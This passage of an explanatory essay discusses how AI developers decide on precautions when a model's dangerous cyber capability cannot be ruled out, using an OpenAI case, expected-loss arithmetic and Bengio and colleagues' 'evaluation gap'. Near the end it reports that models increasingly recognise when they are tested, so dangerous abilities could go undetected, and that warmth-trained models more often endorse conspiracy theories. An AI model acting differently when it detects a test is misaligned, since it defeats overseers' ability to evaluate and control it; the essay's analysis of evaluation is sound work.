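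OpenAI's safety framework grades a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks by levels that include High and Critical. In February 2026 the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. It acted on this possibility without claiming to know that the model had the ability. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level in cybersecurity. The classification suggests that the pause was wise, although one case can't show how often such precautions are justified.

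Whether to take precautions depends on how burdensome they are and how bad the harm would be, as well as on the evidence. Suppose that, if the model has the ability, the precautions would prevent a harm 20 times as large as the burden they impose. They are worth taking whenever the probability that it has the ability is above 1 in 20, or 5%. If the developer thought the probability was 10% before an uninformative test, it is still 10% afterwards, so the precautions are justified. Even the good result described above, with endless failures and a 5% chance of a hidden fault, only brings the probability down to 4.8%, just below that threshold.

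False alarms do harm. Restrictions on a model's hacking skills also hinder people who defend networks, and if developers put every new model in the same high category, the category no longer distinguishes the models that need the most attention. Bengio and colleagues call the wider version of this choice an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Their report makes no policy recommendations. The case for caution is strongest when the harm would be severe and the decision hard to reverse, as it is when a company publishes a model's weights. A limited release is easier to undo and produces evidence.

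Repairing the test can be better than either releasing the model without precautions or always taking them. In the example where the model has a 10% chance of having the ability, the expected loss is two units without precautions and one unit if the developer always takes them. A perfect test would reduce the expected loss to 0.1 units, because the developer would take precautions only when the model had the ability. Such a test would therefore be worth up to 0.9 units.

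Better tests alone won't close what Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap", the poor match between results before release and what happens afterwards. Many benchmarks don't accurately measure the ability they are meant to, and no set of tests can anticipate every use. Even accurate scores can fail to reveal a problem. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of the more reliable versions. Testing for some dangers is also awkward because it may involve asking a model to do part of the work of making a weapon. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

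When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability, outsiders often can't tell how much that reflects a hard question and how much a poor test. Bengio and colleagues note that much of the relevant information stays inside the companies, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A company could publish the same sentence after months of work on controls and elicitation or after running a single faulty benchmark. For others to judge the claim, the company would have to publish the control scores, the methods it tried and the result that would have changed its conclusion.
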